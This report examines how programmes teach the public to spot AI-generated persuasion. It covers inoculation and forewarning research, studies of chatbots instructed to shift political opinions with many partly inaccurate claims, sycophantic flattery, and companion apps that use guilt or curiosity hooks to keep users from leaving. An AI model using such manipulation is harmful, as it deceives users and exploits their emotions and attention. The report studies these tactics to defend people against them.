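# Teaching the public to recognise persuasion in AI-generated content: what programmes teach and whether it works

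## What is this kind of teaching, and why might it work?

Schools, charities, governments and technology companies now teach people to notice how text and images from artificial intelligence (AI) persuade. The lessons range from a paragraph on a screen to a full course. They are part of AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and critically judge AI systems and their output. Their providers hope that people who can see how a message works on them will be less easily persuaded by it. Psychologists have been testing that idea since the 1940s, almost always with human-written messages.

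Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this kind of teaching with a chatbot. Their 1,992 American participants first answered questions about housing, such as how strongly they supported denser building in their own neighbourhood on a scale from 0 to 100. They also chose which of two organisations should get a $100 donation, one opposed to gentrification and one in favour of zoning reform. Each participant then discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). The researchers had instructed the model to push the person's answer up if it started below 40, down if it started above 60, and in a random direction otherwise. Afterwards, participants answered the questions and chose an organisation again.

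Before the chat, some participants read a four-sentence warning that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. Pooling this experiment with a second one, Orchinik and Rand estimate that such warnings cut the shift in opinion by about half. The warning did not mention housing, so it cannot have worked by supplying a better argument.

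### What the lessons contain

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people think, feel or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting emotions and biases, rather than by offering reasons they can assess. For example, a chatbot is persuading when it sets out the likely effects of a zoning rule, with sources, but manipulating if it invents a crime wave to make the same case.

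It can be hard to tell whether an emotional appeal is manipulative. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, built a lesson on the premise that an appeal to emotion is a fallacy, but they concede that a message can be emotionally charged without being fallacious. They respond that a communicator can always present the same content without exploiting emotion. That is true, but the teacher still has to judge how much fear is reasonable when the facts are frightening.

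Technique teaching is instruction in recognising persuasive devices such as fearmongering, flattery, false dilemmas or one-sided selection of facts. A good example is a 19-second video that ran as an advertisement to Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. It shows a made-up headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as an example of fearmongering. The video teaches viewers about the technique but does not tell them who might use it.

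The paragraph in the housing experiment is an intent warning, a notice that an AI system may be, or has been, instructed to persuade. Orchinik and Rand also tried a more specific version, telling participants which answer the model would argue for. Neither warning is entirely about intent. The remark about stressing one side of an issue also teaches a little about technique, and a reader could use it to look for what the chatbot leaves out.

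Artefact training instead teaches people to recognise visible flaws in AI-generated images and videos, such as a hand with six fingers or nonsensical lettering on a shop sign. Someone who masters it can sometimes tell that a picture is AI-generated, but this doesn't show whether the picture is manipulative, since a genuine photograph can have a dishonest caption and an AI-generated drawing can illustrate an honest leaflet. An AI label has the same limitation, because it identifies content or a conversation partner as AI without disclosing its purpose.

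Because all of this is called AI literacy, it is easy to credit one kind of lesson with another's results. The housing experiment supports intent warnings, but it does not show that a lesson on fearmongering would have helped. Few studies have tested technique teaching on AI-generated content, so the case for it relies on theory and on research with human-written messages.

### Inoculation

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccination. In his account, a person who has never had to defend a belief first learns that it is open to attack. This is the threat, and it gives them a reason to prepare. They then meet a weakened form of the attack and are either given a refutation or work one out themselves. When they later face the full-strength attack, they have a motive to resist it and counterarguments to use.

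McGuire's version protects a particular belief against particular arguments. Misinformation researchers, who usually call the method prebunking, teach people to resist manipulative techniques instead. As van der Linden and colleagues describe it, people see a weakened example of a technique along with a refutation or tips on how to spot it. The yoga headline is one such example, too silly to do any harm. The change matters a good deal for AI because a chatbot can produce new arguments faster than any teacher can refute them, while manipulative techniques are fewer and change slowly.

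Protection may spread beyond the examples in the lesson. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by John Banas and Stephen Rains, who found that inoculated people also resisted counterarguments the treatment had not mentioned. Researchers call this "umbrella protection".

Komissarov wants to apply the theory in AI courses by having students experience AI failures themselves while little is at stake, such as an invented citation or a chatbot that agrees with whatever they say. He argues that merely telling students about such failures is what McGuire called a supportive defence, which bolsters a belief without exposing it to attack. McGuire found supportive defences weaker than refutational ones. The comparison seems loose, because telling students that chatbots make things up is closer to warning them than to reassuring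 them, and plain warnings have also worked fairly well. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested his proposal on AI, and his own evidence for it is informal observations from his teaching.

### Forewarning

A separate line of research tests warnings given without a weakened dose of the message. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which people learned that a message against their own view was coming. It excluded inoculation studies because those also give people material about the issue. Across 17 studies that measured opinion after the message, warned people were on average 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people (d = −0.38), and 16 of the 17 found a difference in that direction.

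| Studies measuring opinion after the message | Number of studies | d |
|---|---|---|
| All, compared with unwarned recipients | 17 | −0.38 |
| Warning of intent to persuade only | 5 | −0.45 |
| Warning of topic and position only | 7 | −0.42 |
| Warning of intent, topic and position | 3 | −0.39 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the person | 6 | −0.92 |
| Topic with little at stake for the person | 6 | −0.01 |
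| Distracting task between warning and message | 3 | +0.20 (not significant) |

Wood and Quinn favour the explanation that forewarning works because warned people argue back in their heads. They do so when the topic matters to them, and they cannot do it while busy with something else. Another explanation is reactance, which means that people resist when someone tries to limit their freedom to think as they like. If reactance were the full explanation, a bare statement of intent to persuade should provoke the most resistance, but it provoked about as much as the other warnings.

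Two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977 fit this account. Participants learned the topic and position of a coming message and wrote down their thoughts before it arrived. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, the warned groups ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message. But the groups were small, and a warning typically reduces persuasion without eliminating it or causing a backlash like this one. In seven other studies with a no-message comparison, warned people still ended up slightly nearer the message's position than people who never received the message (d = 0.21), although a more cautious calculation is consistent with no difference.

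Oddly, in the same data, people asked for their opinions after the warning but before the message had already shifted towards the coming appeal (d = 0.37 across 20 studies). Wood and Quinn think people do this to protect their self-respect, because someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by conceding early. The shift was larger when the warning described the source as an expert or the message as highly persuasive, and it almost disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message. A programme that stresses how hard AI is to resist might therefore lead some pupils to concede early, though probably not for long. Pupils' opinions straight after the lesson would also be a poor measure of its effect on persuasion.

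None of these experiments involved AI. In all of them, resistance meant keeping one's existing view, but a warned person who argues back may be arguing against something true.

### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), working in consumer research, argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Shoppers have ideas about what sellers want, which tactics sellers use and how to cope with them, and they draw on these ideas when they encounter an advertisement or a salesperson. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, likewise define this knowledge as both familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by them.

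Wood and Quinn give the example of a telephone salesperson whose greeting is a little too friendly. The listener guesses the motive from the friendliness, and then stops treating the friendliness as a reason to trust the caller. A listener who suspected no motive would have no reason to discount it. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work from 2000 by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani, who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people can spare.

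AI makes the motive behind persuasion harder to identify. In the housing experiment, somebody had written an instruction to persuade, so a warning about it could be truthful. Komissarov is concerned with ordinary assistants, which flatter users because their training rewarded answers that users approved of. A learner who looks for someone trying to manipulate them will not find one, but the flattery may still mislead them.

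The technique-based version of McGuire's theory holds that learners must know a persuasive device to resist it, and predicts that they will then resist it wherever it appears, even in a message from a source they trust. Forewarning research suggests that people can resist without knowing any devices, as long as they expect a persuasive appeal, care about the topic and have attention to spare. Friestad and Wright's model implies that knowledge of devices and knowledge of motives are more useful together, because learners who know only the devices may see them as mere style, while those who know only the motive cannot tell which parts of a message to doubt.

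An experiment could separate these predictions by giving some people the device, some the motive, some both and some neither. Most real lessons combine them. The Instagram video includes both a forewarning and a weakened dose, so its results cannot show which one mattered. The three explanations give little reason to expect artefact training to reduce persuasion, since knowing that a machine made a picture provides neither a device nor a motive. The training could work only if people already discount whatever they think is AI-made.

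### From the lesson to the act

For a programme to change behaviour, people have to learn the lesson, remember it, notice without prompting that it applies, discount the message accordingly, and then act differently. If four in five of the people who reached each step completed it, about a third would complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, but they show how a lesson can work for most people at each step and still change the behaviour of only a minority.

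Teaching can fail at any step. People do not learn when they do not pay attention, and van der Linden and colleagues polled only viewers who had watched at least half of their video. Forgetting is also a known weakness of inoculation. The same researchers cite earlier work in which memory was a leading predictor of how fast the effect faded, and the effects of lessons on a single tactic lasted longer than those of broader lessons.

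Noticing persuasion is the step that tests most often leave out. A quiz that asks whether a headline is manipulative prompts people to look for manipulation. Somebody scrolling on a bus gets no such prompt, and has little of the spare attention that Campbell and Kirmani's work and the distraction experiments suggest matters.

Recognition means correctly identifying a technique or a persuasion attempt, while resistance means being less moved by it in belief or behaviour. Someone can spot fearmongering and still be frightened. Van der Linden and colleagues call identification only a first step, and their poll could not show whether viewers believed the manipulative headline any less. Resistance can also occur without recognition, as when someone who has been warned argues back but cannot name any of the techniques used. A changed opinion may not change what someone does, so the donation question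 in the housing experiment is useful, even though the choice cost participants nothing.

The chain also suggests caution when comparing lessons. People who see an on-screen warning just before a chat have nothing to remember and hardly anything to notice, while pupils have to remember a school lesson for weeks and then recall it without a prompt. If the warning does better in experiments, part of the reason may be that it depends on fewer steps in the chain.

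### The seven devices of 1937

There have been earlier large-scale attempts to teach people to recognise persuasion techniques. In 1937 Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, set up an organisation to help Americans see through propaganda, with money from the department-store owner Edward Filene. Miller had a personal reason for doing this, because he had come to feel that propaganda had tricked him into supporting the First World War, according to *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022). As a young reporter he had been a lead witness against the socialist Eugene Debs, who went to prison for a speech opposing the war.

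His best-known work appeared that November, without his name on it, as the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937). People fall for propaganda, he wrote, chiefly because they fail to recognise it, and they would recognise it more easily if they knew seven common devices:

- name calling, which attaches an ugly label to a person or idea so that the audience condemns it unexamined;
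- glittering generalities, which wrap a programme in words like "freedom" and "honor";
- transfer, which borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a nation or a church;
- testimonial, which links an idea to a particular person or institution;
- plain folks, in which leaders present themselves as ordinary people;
- card stacking, which distorts by emphasis and omission;
- band wagon, the claim that everybody is doing it.

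Card stacking is more or less what Orchinik and Rand warned their participants about almost ninety years later.

Teachers adopted the list at once. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) reports an estimate that one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's methods within a few years. Pupils at a Bronx high school put on a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". One board member praised Miller for explaining complicated fallacies in terms a fourteen-year-old could understand.

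Others at the Institute had doubts early on. Its president, the psychologist Hadley Cantril, complained in 1938 that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle". *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) recounts that the monthly bulletin then turned from labelling devices to investigating who was behind a campaign and what they wanted, while the teaching materials kept the list of devices. Bauer criticises the Institute for presuming that people who had seen the devices and the hidden motives would think and act differently, which skips most of the steps in between, and that clear thinking would lead them to its own progressive politics. Cantril himself passed on the complaint that the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda.

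The longest-lasting worry about this kind of teaching is that it makes people cynical. *Teaching about Propaganda*, by Hobbs and McGee, cites an educator who wrote in 1939 that teachers who had tried propaganda analysis most often objected that pupils became "cynical and 'smarty'". Another asked in 1941 whether the method served democracy or merely taught people to trust no newspaper, commentator or politician. With Europe at war, the columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute for Propaganda Analysis of spreading a "universal skepticism" that helped Hitler.

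Miller replied that perhaps two students in fifty became cynical for a time and that most ended up with a stronger belief in democracy. He also agreed that stopping at detection "may be worse than useless", and he wanted pupils to examine where their own opinions came from. Neither his figure nor the teachers' complaint is based on measurement. To settle the matter, someone would have had to count how often pupils rejected honest messages as well as dishonest ones.

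The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war. The official reason was that analysis of all sides' propaganda was too easy to misuse in wartime, but Miller said the money had run out. By then researchers had begun to test whether learning the devices protected people and, according to Sproule, they quickly found that it did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. The list was also of little use to scholars who wanted to count persuasive features in texts, because its categories overlapped. For example, a politician who calls a tax plan "the American way" is using a glittering generality and arguably transfer as well.

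## Which persuasive features of AI-generated content can be taught?

Clyde Miller wrote his list of devices for people reading propaganda written by other people. Language models seem to persuade in rather different ways, so the list is probably less useful to readers of AI-generated content. Models also have a recognisable style, which may show that a machine wrote a text but not how the text persuades.

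### The style of machine writing

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the output with the human continuations. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, and the word "camaraderie" at 162 times. A classifier using only 66 grammatical and rhetorical features misclassified only 4.2% of the machine texts as human. Versions of Llama 3 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions wrote much more like people, so this training probably produces most of the difference in style.

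Those models are now old, and surface signs go out of date quickly. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) used models from 2024 and 2025 and found more commas and dashes in AI-written persuasion than in human-written persuasion. That had changed by August 2026, according to an analysis by The Economist quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026). It found that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, that ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other chatbot or the human writers, and that chatbots in general used fewer commas than people. A pupil who learned in 2025 that dashes are a sign of chatbot writing would now be wrong about most chatbots.

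Rhetorical habits may last longer. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted an average of 7.13 groups of three parallel items in each model-written document, against 3.73 in documents by human experts. The model-written documents also had fewer than half as many rhetorical questions and more displays of hesitancy. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, reports that experts regard "it's not X, it's Y" as a classic sign of AI writing, and that Barron's found it in 208 corporate documents in a year. Personal experience also tends to disappear from writing done with AI. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, because impersonal argument had replaced the first person.

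Some signs of AI-generated text are visible only across many texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary than models and vary their phrases more, but Modzelewski and colleagues found more varied wording in the machine texts. This is probably because Modzelewski's team compared passages of about 70 words, within which a model rarely repeats itself, while the other study compared whole collections, in which the same phrases recur across texts. For example, the models produced "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 in the human collection. A teacher could show this repetition by putting twenty chatbot answers to one question side by side.

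Pupils would also have to learn more than one machine style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that when six models imitated individual reviewers, each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster. A pupil who mastered all of this would learn little more about a text than they could from an AI label.

### Reasons where people use feelings

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied which persuasive techniques models use when not instructed to persuade. The researchers turned popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the techniques in each reply, using a list of 40. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their turns,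 compared with 22.6% of the most popular human comments on the same posts. They used framing, or presenting a matter so that one side of it stands out, in 34.3% of turns, about 29 percentage points above the human rate. The human comments more often used negative emotion and stories from ordinary individuals.

All but three of the 7,657 model turns contained at least one technique, which reflects the breadth of the list as much as the models' behaviour. Because the list counts giving reasons as a technique, almost any useful answer qualifies as persuasion, and a pupil who used it as a checklist would flag sound advice too. The change that followed an instruction to persuade may be more useful to teachers. Framing rose by a further 18 points, while invitations to the user to reflect fell from about a fifth of turns to 3.7%, so learners could watch for a chatbot that has stopped asking what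 they think.

Language models use the older devices when somebody asks for them. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) compared human and machine propaganda and found that GPT-4o used name-calling about as often as human propagandists did. A lesson based on the 1937 list would therefore still help people recognise some AI-generated propaganda, especially the crude kind.

Software has more trouble detecting persuasion when it is made subtle. Modzelewski and colleagues took 500 persuasive passages from each of three collections (news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit debates) and had four models paraphrase them, intensify them, make their persuasion harder to detect, or write something new from a one-sentence summary. They then asked models to pick out the persuasive texts. Compared with the human originals, detection scores were about 10% higher for texts written from summaries and 20% lower for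 the subtle ones. The intensified texts contained more comparatives and superlatives, while the subtle ones contained more plain statements and more uses of "might", which are also common in careful, honest writing. The test involved no human readers, so it only suggests what pupils might miss.

### Many claims, quickly

Whether models persuade better than people depends heavily on the format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference was close to zero (g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This is insufficient evidence of an overall difference, but it does not show that there is none, because their results varied much more than chance would explain. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of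 the twelve comparisons used a single written message.

Newer models are clearly more persuasive than expert humans in live text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders in text chats with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. Five to ten months later, only 1.9 of an initial 12.9 points of opinion change remained.

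The best evidence on why chatbots persuade comes from three earlier experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average. The models had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers varied the model, the persuasion strategy in its instructions, its training and what it knew about the participant. They then compared each group's opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

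AI models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two well-known methods, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal experiences), were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Further training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by as much as 51%. The successful method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from roughly 6 points to 9, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the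 most successful past conversations did not help.

Personalisation, which has probably caused the most public worry, made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and others learned from data that also included age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no version gained more than one point. A lesson that presents tailored messages as the great danger of AI therefore emphasises one of its weaker means of persuasion, at least for political opinions and short conversations.

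The effective conditions all produced a high number of checkable factual claims. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and an instruction to use facts presumably changes other things too. The 2026 experiments came closer to testing the effect of claims by limiting the AI to human speed and length, with replies of about 50 words after a minute and a half. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Shortening replies removes other content besides claims, so this result supports the idea that the number of claims drives persuasion but does not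 quite settle it.

Models become less accurate as they make more claims. Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81% were rated accurate, but the figure for the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was given the fact-based instruction. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate in the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive. The false claims do not appear to be what persuades people, because one model told to use fabricated information made more of them but was no more persuasive. They seem to be a by-product of making so many claims at once.

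A reader who has learned to look for emotional language may therefore miss the strongest method these experiments found. The 2026 chatbots used fewer emphatic words than their human rivals. Looking for lies would not have helped much either, since people's sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

Earlier work points to the same weakness. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) describes a quiz, run with a model that is now long obsolete, in which players knew that some AI hints would mislead them but still followed a third of the deceptive ones. Players who had seen more truthful hints were worse at rejecting false ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people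 made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction made people follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and left their accuracy about the same.

Pupils can learn that a rapid run of statistics is a persuasive technique, and that nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. They can learn to find and check the one or two claims on which the argument depends, or to ask for the best evidence on the other side. None of these experiments taught such a lesson, so its effect is unknown. It also risks teaching pupils to distrust detail, which would lead them to reject some of the best answers they get. A good answer to a difficult question might contain 25 true and relevant facts, and under the definition used here these are manipulative only when the selection deceives or the pace leaves no chance to assess them.

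### Flattery and the difficult goodbye

The case for teaching people to recognise emotional tactics is stronger where the aim is to keep someone talking. Flattery is the most common worry. In the simulated conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues found that models and people gave compliments at about the same rate, though models did so more often after a user had told a personal story. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of model turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Much of this encouragement is ordinary kindness, so flattery is hard to teach from single examples. One practical test is to ask the same question again from the opposite point of view. If the chatbot praises that view too, its praise is not evidence for either view.

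Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends, partners or confidants, use blunter methods. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, saying goodbye after four pairs of messages. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used manipulation to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, which shows that the behaviour is avoidable.

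The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could then leave or stay. In a later experiment, other participants read one of the companion's replies and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Appeared in this share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
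|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, acted out in words | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

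One of the mildest lines, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", was the most effective. It kept people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell, and curiosity explained much of that effect. The more forceful replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Many of those who replied were simply being polite, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to return later. Participants lost little time and were new to the chatbot, so the experiments cannot show how the same lines affect a lonely person who hears them every night.

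These tactics look unusually teachable. There are few of them, they come at a predictable moment, and the apps used them after only four exchanges, too early for users to have formed any real attachment. A lesson can teach the timing along with the wording, and explain that most of these companies make more money from longer sessions. It can also cover claims to human feeling, such as "I exist solely for you".

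People may recognise a persuasive tactic and still not resist it. Readers rated all five tactics, including the hint of something to come, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but the hint did not make them more inclined to leave the app. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people do not scrutinise such lines. It is equally possible that people noticed the trick and did not mind it, in which case a lesson would have to explain why they should.

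### Pictures that persuade

An image can persuade without an argument. Emotional bait is a picture chosen for the feeling it produces, such as a shivering dog shown above a request for money. Readers can notice the feeling and ask what they have learned about the charity from the picture, which is usually very little.

False evidence contains a factual claim. Someone may present a generated photograph of a flooded street as proof that a particular dam has failed. Pupils can learn to state the claim ("this street flooded today") and then ask what else would exist if it were true, such as other people's photographs from other angles or a report in the local press. They cannot answer that question from the picture alone, even when it has no visible flaws.

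Staged authenticity means making an image look like an amateur snapshot. Poor light, a crooked horizon and a blurred thumb in the corner suggest that an ordinary witness happened to be there, and a generator can add all of these on request. The technique is easy to explain but much harder to recognise in practice, because real witnesses also take bad photographs.

### An appeal, line by line

As an invented example, suppose a campaign group asks a chatbot for a short appeal to save a town's swimming pool and posts it with a generated picture. In this example, the appeal's visitor numbers are correct, the drowning study it cites does not exist, and the council will open a larger pool a mile away before this one closes.

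| The appeal | What a lesson could teach a reader to spot | What only outside checking would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "You're someone who looks past the headlines, so here are the facts." | Flattery, and a promise of neutrality from a group that wants something | Who runs the group |
| "Last year 41,200 people used Millbrook Pool, up 18%." | Nothing wrong with it | That the figures are correct |
| "A study of 63 towns found that drownings rose 27% after a pool closed." | Exact numbers with no author, date or title | That there is no such study |
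| "Closing it would save just £3.10 per household." | Framing: the sum sounds smaller per household than in total | That the town has 60,000 households, so the saving is £186,000 a year |
| "It's not about a budget, it's about whether our children are safe." | Fear, a false choice between money and safety, and a phrase typical of AI writing | Whether the closure would put any child at risk |
| "The council votes on Thursday. Sign before midnight tonight." | Time pressure | Whether signatures after midnight would still count |
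| Picture: a crying child at a padlocked gate | Emotional bait, offered as evidence of a closure that has not happened | Whether the gate, the child or the scene is real |

A pupil who has been taught about fearmongering will probably spot it in the line about children's safety, and perhaps in the picture. The pupil is more likely to miss the invented study, because it sounds like the kind of evidence teachers ask for. The most important fact, the new pool, is missing from the appeal. A pupil who knows about card stacking might wonder what the writer left out, but would have to search for the pool's name or check the council's plans to find out.

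The group could also ask the chatbot to make the appeal more subtle. It might drop the flattery and the frightened children and change "rose 27%" to "might rise by as much as 27%", but keep the imaginary study. The appeal would be just as misleading, but most of what the lesson had taught the pupil to notice would be gone.

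## What do existing programmes teach?

The best-known programmes mostly teach how AI systems work, how to use them well and how to check facts. Some also train people to spot AI-generated pictures and videos. The programmes teach much less about how AI-written arguments persuade, and they rarely warn people about the intent behind them, even though such warnings worked well in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

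### The European framework for schools

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, supported the work. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft, according to Rowe's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). They wanted material that teachers could use in existing subjects, so the final version includes classroom activities, some of which need no computer. It also draws on the AI competency frameworks of UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, according to *AILit Framework*, a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

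The AILit Framework lists 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has three classroom scenarios, one for each level of difficulty. Only one of the 57 scenarios explicitly deals with persuasion by a chatbot. In it, advanced learners study screenshots of chatbots and apps for signs that a product's designers want it to persuade rather than inform. They then discuss with a teacher how "streak" counts, character names and overly agreeable replies might keep people using it.

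This is a good exercise because it connects a device (flattery) with a motive (keeping the user's attention), and Friestad and Wright's model suggests that people need to know about both. It would prepare pupils for the companion apps that make it hard to say goodbye, but it would be less useful against the chatbot in the housing experiment, which was designed to change people's opinions, not to keep them talking.

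Three other scenarios cover influence through personalised social media pages, recommendation systems that may affect how people vote, and misinformation. Another three are about checking an AI system's answer. None has learners search a picture for flaws. Thirty-six of the 57 scenarios fall under the domains of creating, managing and shaping, where learners, for example, decide which steps of an essay to give to AI or design a tool that sorts recycling.

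Two of these could teach more about persuasion than their titles suggest. In one, learners prepare arguments for a class debate, read AI-generated counterarguments chosen by the teacher, and use or reject them to strengthen their own case. This is close to McGuire's original inoculation, although the framework lists it as an exercise in creativity. In the other, teams use AI to write messages for a local campaign, such as one against food waste, and correct anything misleading. A teacher could easily ask which persuasive devices the AI used and whether the team would object to them in a rival's campaign. But the framework doesn't suggest this, and a school could follow it without reaching its one scenario on persuasive chatbots.

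### The PISA test in 2029

The OECD also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and plans to include media and AI literacy in 2029. Governments pay attention to PISA results, so the test may influence lessons more than the framework does. Persuasion is also much more prominent in the test than in the framework. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the test's design, bases tasks on five purposes: persuasion, relationships, learning, entertainment and citizenship.

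In the persuasion tasks, students will have to analyse and use four kinds of appeal: to logic, to emotion, to the speaker's credibility, and to the right moment. The draft cites research on inoculation, and Jon Roozenbeek, a member of its expert group, works on inoculation against misinformation. Its examples of manipulation include emotional language, deepfakes and leaving out key facts. Students at the middle of its three skill levels for analysing content can recognise accurate information presented misleadingly. That skill matters a good deal with chatbots, because the most persuasive ones tend to use many facts.

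In one of the sample tasks, "Flag the Ad/AI", students decide whether each image is an advertisement, or whether it is AI-generated, and explain their answer. It is worth keeping these two skills apart, because one involves judging an image's purpose and the other its origin. If the OECD reported a single score for both, governments could not tell whether their pupils were good at recognising persuasion or at spotting AI-generated images.

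Another sample task tests lateral reading, which means leaving the page to look up what others say about a source. Students might look into an author's expertise and funding, or run a reverse image search to find out where a photograph came from.

Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recognise that a multiple-choice question can prompt thoughts that students would not have had on their own. They therefore plan longer tasks in a simulated browser, with tabs and a search engine, where the test can record what students do. This partly shows whether students check information without being prompted, because a student who never opens a new tab has not checked anything. In their example, though, a chat message tells the student to analyse a news page, which is more of a hint than people get while scrolling.

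The test will measure students' skills but won't show what produced them. Students will report in an accompanying questionnaire how much teaching they have had on media and AI, but those who have had more may do better because they go to better schools. The OECD expects to revise the skill levels after a pilot study and a field trial.

### A legal duty towards staff

EU law requires some AI literacy training, but not for the public. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. Its original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating the systems on their behalf.

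The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025. It and national governments would instead have promoted AI literacy themselves, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies and add public support for AI literacy "within society and the wider population", according to its summary *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

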